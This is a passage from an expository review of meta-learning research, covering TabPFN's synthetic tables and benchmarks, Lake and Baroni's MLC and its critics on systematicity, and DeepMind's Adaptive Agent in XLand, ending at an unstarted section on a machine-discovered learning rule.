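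Theory has clarified where the gain comes from. In *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, Magen and Vardi (2025) analysed a simplified transformer that has to separate two noisy clouds of points in d dimensions. Each task separates the clouds along a different direction, but all the directions lie in the same hidden k-dimensional subspace. After training on enough tasks, the transformer needs a number of examples roughly proportional to k, almost as few as a learner given the subspace in advance. A learner that starts from scratch needs a number proportional to d. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, the transformer needs about a hundredth as many examples. The reduction comes entirely from the shared subspace, and the proof does not cover tasks whose direction lies outside it.

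Kirsch and colleagues made each set of training tasks from a single dataset. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) instead used up to 30 real image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. Their transformer received five labelled pictures from each of five classes and had to classify a new picture. When they tested it on a domain left out of training, accuracy improved as they increased the number of training datasets from 9 to 18 to 27.

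Variety seems to have mattered more than the number of pictures. When Braccaioli and colleagues added many more classes but kept the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on an outside dataset of bird photographs rose from 62% to 89%. Adding more pictures of those classes then raised it only to 90%. This agrees with the GPICL finding that a system needs many different tasks before it develops a general ability to learn.

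On four of six outside datasets, the version with 89% also beat a transformer trained on tasks from ImageNet, which has about eight times as many pictures. But all the versions in this comparison used an image network already trained on ImageNet to turn pictures into features, so the small, curated datasets supplemented large-scale training and didn't replace it.

### TabPFN and its synthetic tables

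This approach has probably had its greatest practical success with spreadsheets. In a typical task, each row describes a patient, the columns contain age and test results, and the system has to predict the diagnosis in the last column. For about twenty years, the best methods for such tables were gradient-boosted decision trees. They combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions, and each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

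TabPFN, short for Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network, is a transformer that researchers in Freiburg first presented in 2022. It takes a whole table as input and predicts the missing labels in context, in a single pass. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a much improved version, trained on about 130 million tables, all synthetic.

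Each table starts as a random network of causes and effects, which statisticians call a structural causal model. The program draws variables and arrows between them, with no loops, and calculates every variable z_i from its direct causes:

z_i = f_i( direct causes of z_i, ε_i )

where f_i is a randomly chosen function and ε_i is random noise. To produce one row, the program puts random numbers into the variables that have no causes and calculates everything downstream. It then picks some variables as the visible columns and another as the one to predict. Finally, it may distort some columns, round values into bins, or delete values at random.

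This procedure contains many human assumptions. It treats the columns of a table as products of a causal process that is partly hidden. Some columns are unrelated to the answer, as is often the case in real tables. The possible functions include small decision trees, which give the transformer practice with abrupt thresholds. Hollmann and colleagues also tuned the generator's settings by checking how well the resulting models did on a set of real tables, separate from those in the final test. The transformer never trained on these real tables, but they influenced the generated tables it did train on.

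The network also has some built-in structure. Each cell exchanges information with the other cells in its row and then with those in its column, so the order of rows and columns should make little difference. GPICL used a plain transformer without this structure.

### Why the predictions are approximately Bayesian

TabPFN minimises the same kind of loss as GPICL, namely minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden labels. The best possible prediction under this loss, for a new row x and a table of examples D, is

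p(y | x, D) = Σ_m p(y | x, m) · p(m | D)

where m runs over all the mechanisms that could have generated the table. The formula takes each mechanism's prediction and weights it by how probable that mechanism is, given the examples. This is what Bayes' rule prescribes.

Suppose half of the training tables come from a mechanism that produces "yes" 90% of the time, and half from one that produces "yes" 50% of the time. A new table begins with three yeses. The first mechanism produces three yeses with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the second with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the probability that the table came from the first mechanism is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%. The chance that the next answer is also "yes" is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%.

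The transformer can learn the answer from its training tables without doing this calculation. About 84% of the tables that begin with three yeses continue with another yes, so the transformer minimizes its loss by giving yes a probability of about 84%. Enough training therefore brings its predictions close to the Bayesian answer, even when there are millions of possible mechanisms, too many to add up one by one. In this respect it resembles hypothesis-based perception, except that the network doesn't keep an explicit list of candidates.

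The result is Bayesian only relative to the synthetic tables, which serve as the prior, the beliefs held before seeing the evidence. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty therefore depends closely on the prior its designers chose. If real hospital data follow a mechanism that the generator rarely or never produces, TabPFN can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

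### The comparison with tree ensembles

Hollmann and colleagues tested how well TabPFN predicted a category on 29 real tables and a number on 28 others. The tables had at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 categories. The researchers repeated the test ten times on each table and rescaled the scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. CatBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, was the strongest single rival.

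| Task | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With its default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to learn and predict a category, and it beat rivals that had four hours for tuning. It also beat AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many models and scored 0.914 after four hours. The rescaling may exaggerate the gaps, since the worst method on a table gets 0 even when all methods are nearly equal. Even so, TabPFN won on most of the tables. With half of the training rows, it did as well as the next best method did with all of them, so it wins fairly clearly at equal data if one counts only data from the task itself.

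The comparison of computation is less one-sided. The 2.8 seconds leave out two weeks of training on eight graphics processors. Tuning a rival for four hours on each of 84 tables would take as long, so the training is worthwhile only when many people use the same model. TabPFN also made predictions more slowly than a trained rival. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, compared with 0.0002 for CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues expected the older methods to do better on larger tables.

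### Where the successors stand in 2026

Prior Labs, a company that employs several of TabPFN's inventors, has since raised these limits considerably. The figures below come from the company.

| Version | Released | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (the *Nature* version) | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
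| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The second version of TabPFN handled ten times as many rows as the first with less than half as many weights, so its progress can't have come from a bigger network. Later versions got much bigger, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports training on more than eight trillion tokens.

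TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tables, ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest version of TabPFN ranks first, 84 points ahead of Google's TabFM and 130 ahead of AutoGluon. On the usual Elo scale, an 84-point lead means winning about 62% of comparisons. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabFM as another transformer trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables from causal models. Much of the evidence for TabPFN comes from its maker, so it is reassuring that a second company got close to the top with the same approach.

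Transformers have less of an advantage when the new rows differ systematically from the old ones. *Beyond IID* (2026), co-written by Prior Labs staff, compared 11 models on 142 tables. Some of these tables were grouped, so that the models had to predict for a hospital or country missing from the training rows. The transformers available then did very well on ordinary tables with up to 100,000 rows, but older methods were still better on grouped data and very large tables. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on this benchmark. Carefully tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large tables, but the gap has narrowed, and it disappears on grouped and time-ordered tables when the largest tables are left out.

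Medical data also give some reason for caution. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, beat TabPFN-3 by 0.819 to 0.792 on the hospital dataset MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on another, eICU. TabPFN-3 did better on three other medical datasets, for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. It scored almost as well with only half of its layers, so much of its size may be unnecessary for tables like these.

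### Who designs the tasks

Hollmann and colleagues present TabPFN as a continuation of the history that Sutton describes, in which learned components replace hand-made ones. That description fits the learning algorithm. Nobody wrote rules for handling missing values, for instance; TabPFN learned to handle them because many of its training tables had gaps. But the paper also calls the approach "exemplar-based declarative programming of algorithms", and people do that programming by choosing the examples.

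The history of the generator supports this second description. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs added tables with rapid oscillations, because the previous version had struggled with them. It also added tables with spatial structure, tables that change over time, and tasks where the new rows fall outside the range of the old ones. For TabPFN-3.5 it added grouped tables, and results on grouped data improved. But Prior Labs also made the network four times larger and changed how it encodes numbers, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new tables. To find out, one would have to train the same network with and without the grouped tables.

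This kind of design is still quite different from writing a rule for each problem, because one generator serves medicine, finance and chemistry. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), for example, applied TabPFN to materials such as explosives without further training. The generator does very well if we judge a piece of human design by how many tasks it serves. Sutton's worry that built-in knowledge will eventually hold a system back also applies less here, because people can widen the generator without redesigning the network.

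TabPFN is weak evidence against scaling, though. It mainly beat tree ensembles, which are hand-designed learning algorithms, and it did so after training on more tables than a person could look at in a lifetime. GPICL likewise became general only after training on thousands of tasks. In both systems, meta-learning seems to be a way of using scale, in which people choose the training tasks instead of designing the learning algorithm.

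That contribution is manageable for tables, because a short program can generate many kinds of realistic tables. Kirsch and colleagues pointed out that generating tasks that are both diverse and structured like the real world is much harder, so they used scrambled pictures instead. A designer who wants a system to master unfamiliar games or puzzles needs a generator whose tasks share the right structure with problems nobody has seen yet.

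## Meta-learning for compositionality: recombining known parts

Many unfamiliar problems are new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can skip twice without having seen anyone do it. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. A task generator that taught it would prepare a system for far more than the tasks it had practised. But critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks cannot reliably learn it.

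### The systematicity challenge

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

A symbolic system easily explains why someone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John." It represents the first sentence as something like LOVES(John, Mary), with a symbol for each person and one for the relation, and it can build LOVES(Mary, John) from the same parts. A neural network spreads the meaning of a sentence over many numbers, and nothing in its design forces the patterns for the two sentences to share any parts, so it may learn both sentences or only one.

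In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network that stored them as a list could behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and nobody knows just three. Good behaviour therefore isn't enough to meet the systematicity challenge. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, but doubted that learning from statistical associations would reliably produce such a system.

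### A stream of invented grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that they had met the challenge with an ordinary transformer. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains the transformer on 100,000 small tasks called episodes. Each episode has its own randomly generated grammar, a set of rules for turning made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Four words stand for one colour each, and three more repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them. The transformer has to answer new queries using up to 14 worked examples, without being shown the rules.

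Here is a shortened episode, adapted from the one that Lake and Baroni also gave to people:

```
Examples
dax                             RED
wif                             GREEN
lug                             BLUE
zup                             YELLOW
dax fep                         RED RED RED
wif blicket dax                 GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug                    BLUE RED
wif blicket dax kiki lug        BLUE GREEN RED GREEN
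dax kiki lug fep                BLUE BLUE BLUE RED

Query
zup blicket dax kiki wif fep    ?
```

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right. "Kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right, and the last two examples show that it applies after the other words. In the query, "zup blicket dax" gives YELLOW RED YELLOW and "wif fep" gives GREEN GREEN GREEN. "Kiki" swaps these, so the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW RED YELLOW. "Zup" appears only on its own in the examples, so a solver has to work out how to use it inside a phrase.

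In the next episode, "dax" might mean blue or "repeat five times". The transformer therefore has to learn each word's meaning in context, as GPICL did with its shuffled labels. It has 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and Lake and Baroni trained it on a single graphics processor.

### People and the model on the same test

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The remaining 25 learned the three functions one at a time, then saw examples that combined them. In all, they saw 14 examples and answered ten queries, with the relevant examples still on the screen.

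The best of ten trained transformers answered all ten queries correctly when it gave its most probable response. To compare it with a group of people, whose answers vary, the researchers also sampled responses according to the probabilities it assigned.

| | People | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
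| Share of errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the words' order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The accuracies are close, but the errors match only roughly. Some of the resemblance also comes directly from the training, because Lake and Baroni replaced the right answer with a human-like mistake in 20% of the training queries, a share they chose to match human accuracy. A symbolic program given the correct rules and the same tendencies to make mistakes predicted people's responses about as well as the network did. The experiment shows that a network can combine fairly systematic behaviour with human-like mistakes, but not that those mistakes arise from learning to combine words.

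The network had a clearer advantage over the symbolic program in a second experiment. Another 29 people guessed what seven unknown phrases might mean, without any examples. Most followed consistent habits, such as giving each word its own colour and keeping the colours in the order of the words. A transformer trained on some participants' guesses predicted the others' guesses considerably better than a program with these habits written into it.

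The meta-training mattered. A transformer of the same design that trained only on the 14 examples got none of the queries right in any of ten runs. GPT-4, one of the leading language models at the time, scored 58%, according to Lake and Baroni's figures, cited by Goodale and Mascarenhas. However, MLC had practised on 100,000 grammars of the same general kind, while GPT-4 and the human participants had no such preparation. By Chollet's definition, the people's 81% is therefore much stronger evidence of intelligence than MLC's 82%.

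### New words and longer sentences

Lake and Baroni then applied the method to two standard benchmarks. In SCAN, a system translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions, here WALK WALK. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the system has to translate commands such as "jump around right twice". In COGS, a system converts English sentences into their logical forms. The benchmark mostly tests whether the system can use a noun or verb in a new role after seeing it once.

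To make episodes for these tests, the researchers shuffled the meanings of words in the existing training data. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next, while words such as "twice" kept their meanings. On COGS, they shuffled nouns only with nouns of the same kind, and certain verbs only with similar verbs. The method therefore relied on people knowing which words behave alike, although Lake and Baroni think a system could plausibly learn these classes from text.

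| Share of wrong answers | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

MLC nearly eliminated these errors, though ordinary training already did fairly well on COGS. But when SCAN required longer action sequences than in training, MLC got every answer wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of COGS sentence with new and more complex structures. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to a lack of productivity, the ability to handle ever longer and more complex expressions, which they distinguish from systematicity. The distinction is reasonable, but flexible intelligence needs both, because a new problem may well have more steps than any the system has practised.

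A hand-designed procedure can solve the length problem. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) describes MIRAGE, in which a small transformer trained on random grammars carries out only one step of a translation at a time. A separate program stores the result, replaces the finished part of the command with a single symbol, and returns the shortened command to the transformer. MIRAGE got 99.35% of the longer SCAN commands right, compared with 13.58% for an ordinary transformer trained on SCAN.

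This result depends on having the correct rules. MIRAGE includes methods for extracting them from examples, but when Noviello and colleagues introduced small errors into the number of words each rule applied to, accuracy over the whole benchmark fell below 0.1%. The built-in loop is useful because it lets a network repeat a step it has learned reliably, and it isn't specific to SCAN. The rule format is more restrictive, and MIRAGE hasn't yet been shown to work where the rules are less tidy.

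### What the critics found

In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas reported tests of the most accurate version of MLC, which had trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new queries at random, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The model answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. Its perfect score on the original ten queries was therefore misleading.

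The model failed on some phrases that were very similar to ones it got right. In the words of the episode above, it could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but often failed on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". It got the second phrase right for only 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the researchers shuffled the order of the examples. Its success also depended on the colour assigned to the word that had appeared only on its own, which should make no difference to a system that has learned the rule. With the original order of examples, it was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

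The third set of tests used different rules. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The model couldn't learn a word that repeated a colour nine times, or one that left a colour unchanged. It couldn't even copy answers involving these words when those answers were in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new models without rules of length four. These models couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had trained on both shorter and longer rules.

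Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that meta-learning may be extremely useful but hasn't yet closed the gap between neural networks and symbolic systems. They think MLC fails even a test of behaviour, and that better behaviour still wouldn't explain why minds are systematic. They did not give the new queries to people, though they strongly suspect people would do better. That seems plausible, particularly for repeating something four times, but human participants got about a fifth of the original queries wrong.

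Lake and Baroni anticipated some of these failures. They wrote that MLC works when a new episode resembles those in its training, and that it can't be expected to handle kinds of generalisation it hasn't practised. Repeating a colour nine times is outside what it practised. The failures on ordinary queries from the original grammar are harder to explain this way.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) report a still more awkward result for MLC in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, published in November. Their retrained transformer scored 95.2% on new queries from the original 200 validation episodes. But Woydt and colleagues had already found that 179 of the 200 grammars combined the same kinds of functions as some grammar in the training data, with different words and colours. A high score on those 179 mostly shows that a model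 can put new words into familiar patterns.

Willkomm and colleagues therefore tested a combination of two familiar functions, one that swapped the phrases on either side of it and one that kept them in order. The transformer was given examples of each function and of the two together, and could reproduce them all. But it got every query wrong when a chain used swap, keep and swap again, even though it could answer both parts of the same query separately 98.8% of the time. In about 80% of cases, it answered as if all three functions were swaps. The rules and query lengths were within the range of its training, so the condition Lake and Baroni had set doesn't explain the failure.

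Making the network larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. Doubling the transformer's width from 128 to 256 raised its accuracy on the validation queries by only 2.1 percentage points. Giving it more examples could even lower its accuracy. A version trained with 15 examples per episode fell from 88% to 41% when Willkomm and colleagues gave it 40 examples instead of 25. A person trying to work out a rule would normally find extra examples helpful, or at worst redundant.

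### Practice as an explanation

The best defence of MLC is that the classic failures of neural networks may come from how they were trained. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that ordinary training gives a network neither a reason to combine parts systematically nor a chance to practise, yet researchers blame the network's design when it fails a test of that skill. MLC trains the network on the skill directly.

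People may need practice too. Irie and Lake point to evidence that pre-school children can combine visual functions in ways that infants apparently can't. Children constantly meet new words and have to use them in new sentences, and they later spend years at school learning mathematics and other formal skills. If everyone gets plenty of practice using names in different roles, that could begin to explain why nobody understands "John loves Mary" without also understanding "Mary loves John".

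But Irie and Lake concede that a system that has practised one kind of problem will probably not generalise to very different ones, and that people usually have to design the practice episodes. They also knew of no successful meta-learning model whose training resembled a child's experience in both content and amount. Willkomm and colleagues add that practising the failed chain would just give the network another familiar pattern. They suggest training on a wider range of grammars to see whether such failures disappear or move to other combinations.

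There is some evidence that suitable practice can produce more than pattern matching. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to calculate

b^(a^x) mod 59

that is, the remainder after dividing by 59. Each training sequence first gave examples of a^x and b^x separately, using the same remainder operation, and then examples of the combined calculation. A second group of transformers saw the same kinds of calculation, but never the parts and the whole in one sequence.

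When Lee and colleagues tested pairs of a and b that had not occurred together in training, the first group made relatively few errors on the combined calculation, even before seeing an example of it. The researchers could also recover the intermediate results from the activity inside these networks much more successfully than from the second group. Networks that had seen few combined examples in each training sequence failed when the examples of the parts used different values of a and b from those in the combined calculation, which showed that they were using the parts. With more combined examples per sequence, the networks also began to learn the whole calculation directly, so a small change in the training material could make them less compositional.

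### Language models on compositional tests

Irie and Lake note that ordinary text often introduces a new idea and then uses it in a different combination, which may also give language models practice in combining ideas. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) argues that language models have already shown that unstructured text can produce a bias towards compositional solutions, although they learn from orders of magnitude more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

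*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made a direct comparison that still favoured the small meta-trained model by a wide margin. It replaced the made-up words with coloured shapes on a grid. In one episode, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip over, and objects near a certain grey shape grow. The examples show these rules singly and in pairs, and the system has to apply all three to a new object.

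| System | Correct grids |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained with MLC, 5.7 million weights | 78.26% |
| Puzzle-trained language model, 8 billion weights, with test-time training | 78.20% |
| The same language model without test-time training | 0.70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 0.53% |

The MLC model matched a language model about 1,400 times its size. But it had trained on nearly 83,000 episodes of this kind, while the three general-purpose models had only their instructions and the examples. Its training did not include the combinations in the test. It also needed examples that showed the rules in pairs. When Mondorf and colleagues left those out, its average accuracy across four versions of the data fell from 87% to 21%.

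The general-purpose models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before. Gemini 3 Pro's later results on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles also combine rules, suggest that scores close to zero are out of date for leading language models.

Newer results for smaller language models are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models from 2024 with seven and eight billion weights. Even with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct complete answers, the models scored only about 23% on SCAN's longer commands, where MLC scored zero. On COGS they scored between 81% and 84%, whereas transformers scored only 16–35% on its new combinations when the benchmark appeared in 2020 (*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, 2026). MLC's overall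 advantage on COGS is small, because it scored more than 99% on 18 of the 21 problem types but zero on the other three, which averages about 85% if every type counts equally.

These studies don't show whether MLC would beat the strongest language models of late 2026. MLC is still much smaller, and it remains an efficient way to learn a narrow family of tasks when people can generate plenty of practice examples. Scaling up ordinary data may not be enough to teach models to recombine known parts. In experiments with images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that more data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, but a greater variety of combinations did. Lake and Baroni suggested giving large language models that variety by alternating their usual training with episodes in which they have to combine newly introduced words.

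## The Adaptive Agent: meta-learning by reinforcement at scale

Lake and Baroni gave their transformer examples to learn from, but a player in an unfamiliar game has to produce its own by trying things, and what it tries determines what it can find out. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to gather information this way by giving it several attempts at the same task, letting it keep its memory between them, and training it on the total reward it collects.

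### Learning when to explore

After each attempt the task starts again from the beginning, but the agent remembers what happened. After the last attempt, the researchers clear its memory and give it another task. The outer loop searches for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E_{m,k} [ Σ_{i=1…k} Σ_{t=1…T} γ^{(i−1)T+t} · r_{i,t} ]

Here m is a task drawn at random, k is the number of attempts, T is the number of steps in an attempt, and r_{i,t} is the reward at step t of attempt i. E is the average over tasks and over chance events within them. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. The agent adapts entirely in context, choosing each action based on all its observations, actions and rewards since its first attempt at the task.

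Because the sum covers every attempt, an action that earns nothing can still raise J if it reveals something useful for later. Imagine a room with a locked door, four objects and a coin. One of the objects opens the door, and which one it is changes from task to task. The prize behind the door is worth 10 points and the coin 4. In one attempt, the agent has time to fetch the coin, or to carry one object to the door and take the prize if it opens, or to examine the lock until it knows which object fits. With three attempts, it can expect these rewards:

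| Strategy | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coin every time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Guess, trying a new object after each failure | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Examine the lock, then use the right object | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

An agent with one attempt should take the coin, but an agent with three attempts earns the most by examining the lock first. The agent learns this without being told. Early in training it sometimes examines the lock by chance and then does better on later attempts, so the outer loop makes that sequence of actions more likely. The weights can't simply store the right object, because a different one may open the door in the next task.

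The better strategy depends on the discount, though. If each attempt counted only 40% as much as the one before, fetching the coin every time would be worth 6.24 points and examining the lock first only 5.6.

Researchers introduced this kind of training in 2016. The best-known early system, RL², used a recurrent network, the family of designs that includes the LSTM. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) reports that RL² found optimal strategies for simple gambling problems but did poorly on harder tasks, such as controlling simulated bodies.

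### A world with 10⁴⁰ tasks

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) then tried the method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learns in a simulated 3D world called XLand 2.0. A program generates each task by combining a landscape, a goal such as holding a black cube, and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The program can hide some or all of the rules from the player.

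In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. The player therefore has to experiment, remember which combination failed, and avoid it after the reset.

XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and Bauer and colleagues generated 25 billion of them to train their main single-player agent. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and in training AdA had up to six attempts at each task. AdA receives a small first-person picture of the world, along with the goal and any visible rules in a code that lists the shapes and colours involved. It therefore has to learn to recognise objects in the picture, but it doesn't have to work out the goal.

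### Memory, curriculum and teacher

AdA's transformer keeps a record of its activity over about 1,800 earlier steps, or six attempts of the maximum length. When Bauer and colleagues compared networks of equal size, an ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt. Letting it look up stored information from earlier steps recovered most of the transformer's performance. GPICL had also depended heavily on the size of its memory.

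Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn much from them. The team tested two automatic ways of choosing better ones. The simpler method compares the agent with a player that does nothing. It keeps a task only if doing nothing earns little and the agent's own scores vary without being consistently high. The other method keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's forecasts are worst. If V_t is the reward the agent expects from step t onwards, the error of its forecast is

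| r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − V_t |

If an agent predicted 10 points, received none and now predicts 4, its error is about 6 when γ is close to 1. The method uses errors from the last attempt because large errors are normal while an agent is still exploring. Both methods clearly beat random selection, and the archive worked best when the agent had many attempts. The chosen tasks also became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method was designed to select for complexity.

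Large networks were hard to train from scratch. An agent with 265 million transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues solved this with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. For the first four billion steps, the large network also learned to match the action probabilities of a small, already trained teacher. It then outperformed the small network. Distillation helped even when the student and teacher were the same size and the comparison counted the experience of both.

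### AdA and human players

Bauer and colleagues first tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in its training set. On more than 80% of them, its score on the last attempt was higher when it was given more attempts. It still did as well on the first attempt as an agent trained only on single attempts.

To compare AdA with people, the team designed 30 new tasks by hand and recruited 100 players. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Because people's memories can't be reset, each player did each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. Both AdA and the players improved with more attempts. On most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the players, especially over the first few attempts. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is better evidence than the difference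 in scores.

People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also solved some tasks that the players couldn't, probably because those tasks required difficult movements.

Within XLand, AdA thus needed about as much trial and error as people did to adapt to a new task, which is impressive for an agent that sees only pixels and a coded goal. But it needed far more relevant practice beforehand. It had trained for 100 billion steps, which at 7.5 observations per second is more than 400 years of continuous play, not counting the teacher's training. The human players had a lifetime of experience handling objects, but their experience of XLand itself was only 23 practice tasks.

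The experiments show that AdA explores and remembers, but not that it deliberately gives up reward to learn more. It scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, although it could see how many remained. In the room with the locked door, such an agent would either take the coin even with several attempts left or examine the lock even with only one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that giving up early reward may not increase total reward in XLand, or that the discount made AdA give too little weight to later reward.

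AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although its training had never included any. When an expert version of the agent controlled the first attempt, AdA did better on the remaining attempts than it did without a demonstration, but it couldn't fully reproduce what the expert had done.

### What improved with scale

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of its memory and the set of training tasks in separate experiments.

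| What they increased | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer weights | 6 to 265 million | Better after equal training steps; best at about 57 million with equal total compute |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Better, including at equal compute |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Better, with a larger gain for the larger network |
| Variety of landscapes | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | Larger networks eventually did worse in the empty room, but kept improving with many worlds |

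Larger networks helped most when the agent had many attempts and on the tasks where it scored lowest, but they used much more computation per step. With the same total computation, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a medium-sized network performed best as a result. Bauer and colleagues suspect that their software made large networks unnecessarily slow at choosing actions. When they counted only the computation used for learning, larger networks still performed better, but by a smaller margin.

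A longer memory helped even when the shorter one could already hold all the attempts. But to keep improving for longer, the agent also needed more attempts during training. After training with at most six attempts, AdA stopped improving after about 13. With up to 24 attempts in training and four times the memory, it kept adapting for more than half an hour.

The landscape experiment is the most relevant to Sutton's argument because it shows that more computation can stop helping when there is too little left to learn. Among agents trained in the empty room, performance fell once the transformer had more than 42 million weights, even though they had as many tasks as the agents trained in 4,000 worlds. The two groups had different teachers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, GPICL and the transformers that Braccaioli and colleagues trained on image datasets also benefited from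 more varied tasks.

### How researchers see it now

In a survey first published in February 2026, Hoppmann and Scholz still call AdA, a system from January 2023, the state of the art in meta-reinforcement learning. That ranking isn't based on a direct comparison. Hoppmann and Scholz also criticize researchers for testing their systems on different benchmarks and often not defining their performance measures clearly.

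Later researchers mostly tried to make the approach more flexible or reduce the computation it needs. In AMAGO, from late 2023, one part of the network converts different kinds of observations into a common format, so researchers only have to replace that part when they move to a new environment. AMAGO can also learn from experience collected by earlier versions of itself. HTrMRL and ECET process each attempt separately and then relate whole attempts to one another, which reduces training computation.

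Hoppmann and Scholz see a broader shift from hand-designed ways of learning to learn towards large general models in which this ability emerges by itself. They argue that meta-learning still matters as a separate field where computation or data are scarce. A small device that has to adapt to a narrow range of conditions doesn't need a model like AdA, and many medical applications still use MAML, which is much simpler. This defence is sensible but modest, since it gives up the claim that specially designed meta-learners are the better route to general flexibility.

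### A machine-discovered learning rule

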